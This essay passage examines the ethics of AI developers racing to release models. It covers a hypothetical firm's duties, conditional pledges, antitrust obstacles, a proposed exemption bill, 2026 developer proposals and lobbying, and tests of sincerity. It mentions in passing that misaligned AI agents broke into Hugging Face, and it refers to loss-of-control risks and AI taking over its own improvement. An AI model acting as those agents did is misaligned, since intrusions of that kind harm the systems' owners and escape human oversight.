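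Gilabert gives a related reason for modesty. He thinks people who benefit from an arrangement that falls short of justice should show some humility toward those who do badly under it, even if nothing better is feasible yet. A developer that profits from releasing half-tested models should not advertise them as examples of responsible development, even if no rival does better.

Finally, Alder must be ready to withdraw the model. It may learn next month that the weakness is general, or that its precautions do not work. Withdrawing the model is then one of the few things it can certainly do, unless it has let itself become dependent on the revenue. Alder therefore needs to prepare, for example by keeping enough cash to survive a withdrawal and deciding in advance what evidence would trigger one.

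Developers should also be ready to act when conditions improve. Gilabert argues that people should keep the best outcome in mind while it is out of reach, partly so that they can pursue it as soon as it becomes feasible. If Birch postpones its release by four months, Alder loses its reason to hurry and should start the full test that day.

### What Celeste owes if she steps down

Celeste must also decide whether to hand over power to Delia before it corrupts her, and Gilabert feels pulled in both directions. When Celeste thinks of herself as free to choose, it seems she ought to stay and resist corruption, but when she looks at herself from the outside and predicts what she will do, it seems she ought to make way for Delia. Treating herself as having no more choice than a falling stone would be inaccurate and morally suspect, but ignoring her weaknesses would show a lack of self-knowledge.

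Gilabert thinks the politician would still have other duties even if she were right to step down. She should feel regret or remorse at not doing what would have been best, and she should work on her character, for instance by getting help to strengthen her resolve. She should also try to change the rules of her party and the political system so that they discourage corruption.

The same would be true of Alder's directors if they chose the shorter plan of blocking dangerous functions and warning the hospitals because they expected to give in to investors halfway through a full test. A company probably can't feel regret, but its directors can. They can also admit publicly that the hospitals are getting less protection than Alder owed them, instead of claiming that the plan is all anyone could ask of the company.

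A company can arrange self-discipline more easily than a person can, because it can change who makes its decisions. Besides giving an outside laboratory control over the next test, Alder's directors could tell investors before the next share sale that the company will sometimes delay a release for months. They could also practice by holding back a less important product, which would show them and their investors that the company can survive a delay.

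Reform would extend these changes to the rest of the industry, so that investors could not move their money to a faster competitor. This is the hardest part, and Alder may fail at it through no fault of its own. The directors have less excuse for failing to change their own company. If they say next year that they would again give in after six weeks, the hospitals can fairly question whether the directors should still be making these decisions.

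## What developers can do to ease the race, and what they have done

Changes within Alder would not stop Birch from releasing in two weeks. To ease that pressure, Alder has to change what Birch expects, what Birch gains by hurrying, or what the law lets the two firms do together. Developers have several ways to do this, but each addresses a different obstacle, so a developer that picks the wrong one can put in a lot of effort with little effect.

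### Which obstacle each step changes

The easiest step is a conditional pledge. Alder could announce that it will test every new model for three months if Birch does the same. This helps if both firms would rather be careful together but each doubts that the other will be, though not if Birch would hurry whatever Alder did.

With more than two firms, the terms of the pledge matter greatly. Suppose five developers would each test their models if enough others did. Alder and Cedar each need one other firm to be testing, and the remaining three need two, three and four. Every condition would be met if all five tested, but nobody starts because each is waiting for another firm. If Cedar tests anyway, Alder joins, then the firm that needs two others, then the last two in turn. But if that third firm needs four others instead of two, only Cedar and Alder test. A contract that takes effect once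 all five have signed avoids the problem because nobody has to go first.

Outside verification helps when firms are willing to keep an agreement but cannot see whether others are keeping it. Suppose Birch has promised three months of testing and could gain $200 million by secretly stopping after one. If discovery would cost it $500 million in lost business, cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. An inspector working inside Birch could have a much better chance of discovering the cheating than Alder would from reading Birch's public statements.

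Shared standards address disagreement about what counts as careful. Without them, Alder and Birch might both promise "thorough testing", with Alder meaning three months and Birch three days. Voluntary standards can also shape later laws. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The danger of shared standards is that the least careful developer determines how strict they are.

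Binding law changes the payoffs, so it also works on a firm that doesn't want to cooperate. In the original payoff table, a firm gains 1 point by going fast whatever its rival does, so a fine worth more than 1 point would make caution the better choice for both. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills of this general kind. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), one would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and another would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

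The US government has shown it can slow a release within weeks. In 2026 it used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, so a developer could not have planned around them or trusted that its rivals would be treated the same way.

International agreement addresses the fear that a foreign developer will take the lead while domestic ones wait, but it is the hardest step because governments have to negotiate it and compliance is difficult to verify. Developers can also do something about this fear. Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony that distillation has helped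 cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If that is right, part of the pressure from China depends on how widely American developers release their best models. Limiting early access to trusted partners could slow Chinese companies down, but only if all the leading developers did it, since access to any one of their models might be enough.

### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

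Such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not a defense.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a professional society defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition endangered the public. The society's code of ethics barred its 69,000 members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work on bridges and buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and agreed with the trial court that there was no need to determine whether bidding made buildings less safe. Under the "rule of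 reason", which courts apply to many agreements, they consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the industry concerned.

Alder and Birch would face the same difficulty if they agreed to release nothing for six months. They could prove that the delay saved lives and still lose in court. The court might not even apply the rule of reason, because an agreement to delay products resembles an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal in itself. The two chief executives would therefore need a lawyer on the phone call that looked like an easy way to correct their false beliefs about each other.

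However, the ruling leaves developers more freedom than this suggests. The Court observed that an engineer can lawfully decide independently not to quote a price. Likewise, Alder can delay its own model for as long as it wants. The Court also accepted that some professional norms promote competition by regulating it. A common method of testing models would let customers compare them, so it should be easier to defend than a common release date. The Court added that arguments against competition in a particular industry should be made to Congress. Since 1961 it has generally protected competitors that jointly ask for a law, even one that would limit competition. Alder and Birch can therefore lobby together for a statute that requires a three-month test, even though they may not be free to agree on one themselves.

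Fear of antitrust law still deters useful cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers, and that official opinions on a proposed collaboration often take months. In late 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for an exemption, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than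 the debate suggests.

A lawsuit soon gave the cautious lawyers some support. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements to allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

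Whether or not the suit succeeds, it shows that the conditional pledges moral philosophers recommend carry legal risk. A developer that states its terms publicly so that rivals can match them also creates evidence that can be used against it.

### The proposed exemption

Congress could remove much of this risk. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would allow companies to share information about certain AI dangers, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those dangers. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the danger and the scope of the restriction, but would not need its approval.

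The bill sets real limits. A company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. The government could still stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the overall danger. But the notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so the hospitals might never learn what Alder and Birch had agreed to or why.

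*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, but the bill's text goes much further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. But according to the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit, Congress had still enacted no exemption, and experts were still debating in mid-November whether it should.

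Most of the experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another worried that if safety could justify a restraint on competition, other social goals soon would too. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers in September. Alder's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of private lawsuits.

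Other critics doubt the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere.

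Wanting both is consistent, because a law takes time to pass and companies may need to cooperate in the meantime. But if developers get their exemption first and announce a voluntary slowdown, legislators may conclude that the problem is solved. The exemption would then be like Birch's offer of a two-week pledge, an improvement that prevents a better one. A sensible exemption would expire after a year or two, so that companies still had a reason to support the law.

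Competition law is thus a soft constraint in its own right. It gives developers a good excuse for not signing a private pact to slow down, and a partial excuse for talking to rivals less than safety would require. But it cannot excuse Alder for skipping its own test, and Alder can still ask for a law.

### What developers asked for in 2026

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that outside experts should have to test them before release. He wanted the government to have the power to block any model that posed unacceptable risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wrote that Anthropic had until then mainly supported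 disclosure laws because the dangers had been too unclear for stricter rules.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed on July 28. Its signers asked for government help in building tools to pace AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

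A signature may be most of what a junior engineer can offer. But the signers also included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They can change what their companies do, so signing fulfills much less of their duty.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models could do. He thought every frontier developer should act as if that incident had happened to it. He argued that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress,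 and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for other developers to do the same. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. They had started work by November. Steps like this make later agreements possible, because rivals who can read an independent report have less reason to assume the worst about the company.

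On November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. According to Lotz's summary, they proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. This shared support for limits is significant because the two companies are fierce competitors. But OpenAI's "evolving limits" will remain vague until it says what the limit is today and who would enforce it.

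The developers had also made joint promises to the government. On September 29 several of them joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators. In December, Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

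The Accord is easier to check than most promises about safety because it sets dates and names companies. If Meta has no auditor in January, the public will know. But hiring an auditor does not delay a model, and companies do not have to act on what their auditors find. The Accord will ease the race only if the standards due in January limit what a developer may do when it fails an audit.

### What they paid for

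Developers have also spent money on politics, some of it against measures that would ease the race. The main dispute has been over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. States have led AI regulation in the United States, so pre-emption without a strong federal replacement would remove most of the rules that bind Alder and Birch equally.

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Later that spring, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without a federal safety law to replace state rules. Amodei publicly opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

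Much larger sums then went into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was another main backer. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

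On these figures, the two campaigns against state rules had more than eight times as much money as Anthropic gave to the other side. Anthropic could have given more, since $20 million is about 0.03% of its annual revenue at the recent rate. Ordinary lobbying is cheaper. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

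A developer can want a single national rule without opposing regulation. A company that sells in 50 states has a fair complaint if each state requires a different test. Some newer proposals address this complaint. ArcaMax describes a House bill that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, and would leave states free to regulate how people use the models. Whether a developer is acting in good faith depends on what it offers in exchange for the state laws it wants removed.

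Anthropic has offered to accept less regulation than its essays suggest. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also pre-empt some state laws.

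Suppose again that Alder's release carries a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the draft's threshold, but a lawyer for Alder could plausibly argue that a danger with a 99% chance of never happening is not "imminent", as the draft requires. Amodei's June essay had asked only that the risk be "unacceptable". An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents proposals the company has advocated since June. A narrow bill may also have a better chance of passing. But if legislators treat a safety company's draft as the strictest reasonable bill, they may pass something weaker.

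### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objects to letting an industry design its own rules. He argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about the evaluators because they would need the company's permission to work there, whereas bank supervisors have the force of government requirements and large fines behind them. The evaluators might also soon want jobs at Anthropic if it paid its own engineers many times as much. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor failed to stop its fraud.

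This criticism is largely right about the present arrangement. It lasts only as long as Anthropic agrees to it, and no evaluator can stop a release. But the criticism does not show that having no evaluators would be better. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has already published the unwelcome judgment that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an important threshold by mid-July. In November, Amodei also proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which concedes Karpf's main point. Whether the public could then rely on them would depend on details such as who pays. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wanted another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

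Karpf's worry is about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. The worry is more serious for some rules than for others. A compulsory audit, like a long test, burdens small developers more than large ones. A rule that makes everyone stop improving their models for six months also protects whoever is ahead, because nobody can overtake them. But a cap on capability puts the leader at a disadvantage, since rivals can keep improving until they reach the cap. It therefore matters whether a rule recommended by a leading developer would preserve that developer's lead or give rivals time to catch up.

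Another common complaint is that the companies are asking the government to stop them from doing what they could stop doing themselves. This is fair when applied to a developer's own safety tests, but less fair when applied to the pace of the whole industry, which no developer can reliably set alone. To answer the complaint, a company making a sincere request should describe what it is already doing without the law. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI could do this, since each had delayed training or a release.

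Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at GovAI, make the opposite criticism. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it explained that one careful company cannot solve a collective problem. They find this plausible but argue that it commits Anthropic to pushing harder for regulation, and in March they thought the company was doing less than its own reasoning required. Karnofsky, who led the revision, had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. That is a weak reply from a company with Anthropic's resources, because leading developers can affect how likely regulation is. The June proposals, the draft bill and the November essay partly answer the criticism, but it still applies to money and to the gap between what the company proposes in essays and what it puts into a bill.

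In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate, so he thinks bringing other developers closer to them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

### Telling effort from an alibi

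A developer that wanted an excuse rather than a slower race would do four things that can be tested: make promises that require little sacrifice, contradict them in private, keep them too vague to check, and attach conditions that are never met.

Cost is the most obvious sign of sincerity, but it shows good faith only to the extent that it exceeds what the company gains by looking careful. Suppose a reputation for safety would bring Alder $100 million in sales and recruits. Alder would sign a petition whether or not it cared about the hospitals, because signing costs nothing. A delay that cost $500 million would be much better evidence that it cared. But if the reputation were worth $600 million, even a cynical company would delay. An inexpensive step that works, such as warning the hospitals, is still worthwhile.

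Judging whether a developer is consistent requires comparing its speeches with its lobbying. A company may oppose a badly written safety law, but it should then say what it would support instead, and put as much effort into the replacement as into defeating the original.

A promise is verifiable if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. For example, they could tell if a company broke a promise to hire an auditor by December 31, but not if it broke a promise to "take safety seriously."

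The final test of a conditional pledge is whether it would ever take effect. It should name the rivals that matter, the conduct they must match, the evidence that would be enough, and what the developer will then do. If Birch met Alder's terms and Alder could still find a reason to wait, the pledge was only an excuse for not acting. Because such pledges carry antitrust risk, a developer could instead address its terms to legislators, naming the exact rule it would accept for itself and its rivals.

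Anthropic does best on these tests but has weaknesses. It gave up part of its lead by holding back its Mythos models. Its 14-day wait before using a new model in research is short but easy to measure, and the evaluators can publish what they find. It has supported state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It does worse on consistency, because its draft bill would give the government less power than Amodei's essays imply and would override some of the state rules he says should mostly survive. The conditional pledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy are also weak, because one careless rival close behind can release the company from its promises to delay.

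OpenAI has also made real sacrifices, by pausing training and canceling a model it could have sold. It deserves credit for talking to its rivals without waiting for an exemption, which exposed it to a lawsuit. But it has been inconsistent. Brockman helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law, and a year later he signed an essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He gave the money personally, and he may sincerely prefer federal rules. But unless OpenAI puts a comparable effort into passing a specific federal law, legislators have good reason to judge its position by the campaign rather than the essay. The limits it proposed also need numbers before anyone can verify compliance with them.

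Meta's record is the least convincing of the three. Its chief scientist signed the July petition, and the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has joined the White House's plan for auditors, but these steps required little sacrifice. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Its planned spending on state elections is more than three times Anthropic's gift. Meta could improve its position quickly by saying which safety law it would support.

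The evidence about other developers is more limited. Google DeepMind has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on coordination, and its chief executive has said he would probably favor a joint pause, but Google has also asked for pre-emption. Musk responded favorably to the September essay, but SpaceXAI was still outside the Frontier Model Forum in August and signed only the safety chapter of the European code.

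Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. But a White House official has accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling one of Anthropic's models, and Just Security notes that safeguards do not reliably survive such copying. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to settle this between themselves. Their governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He has suggested that the governments begin with agreements that serve everyone's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A developer that cites China as its reason for hurrying should be able to show that it has pressed its own government for such agreements, and not only for tighter controls on Chinese access to chips.
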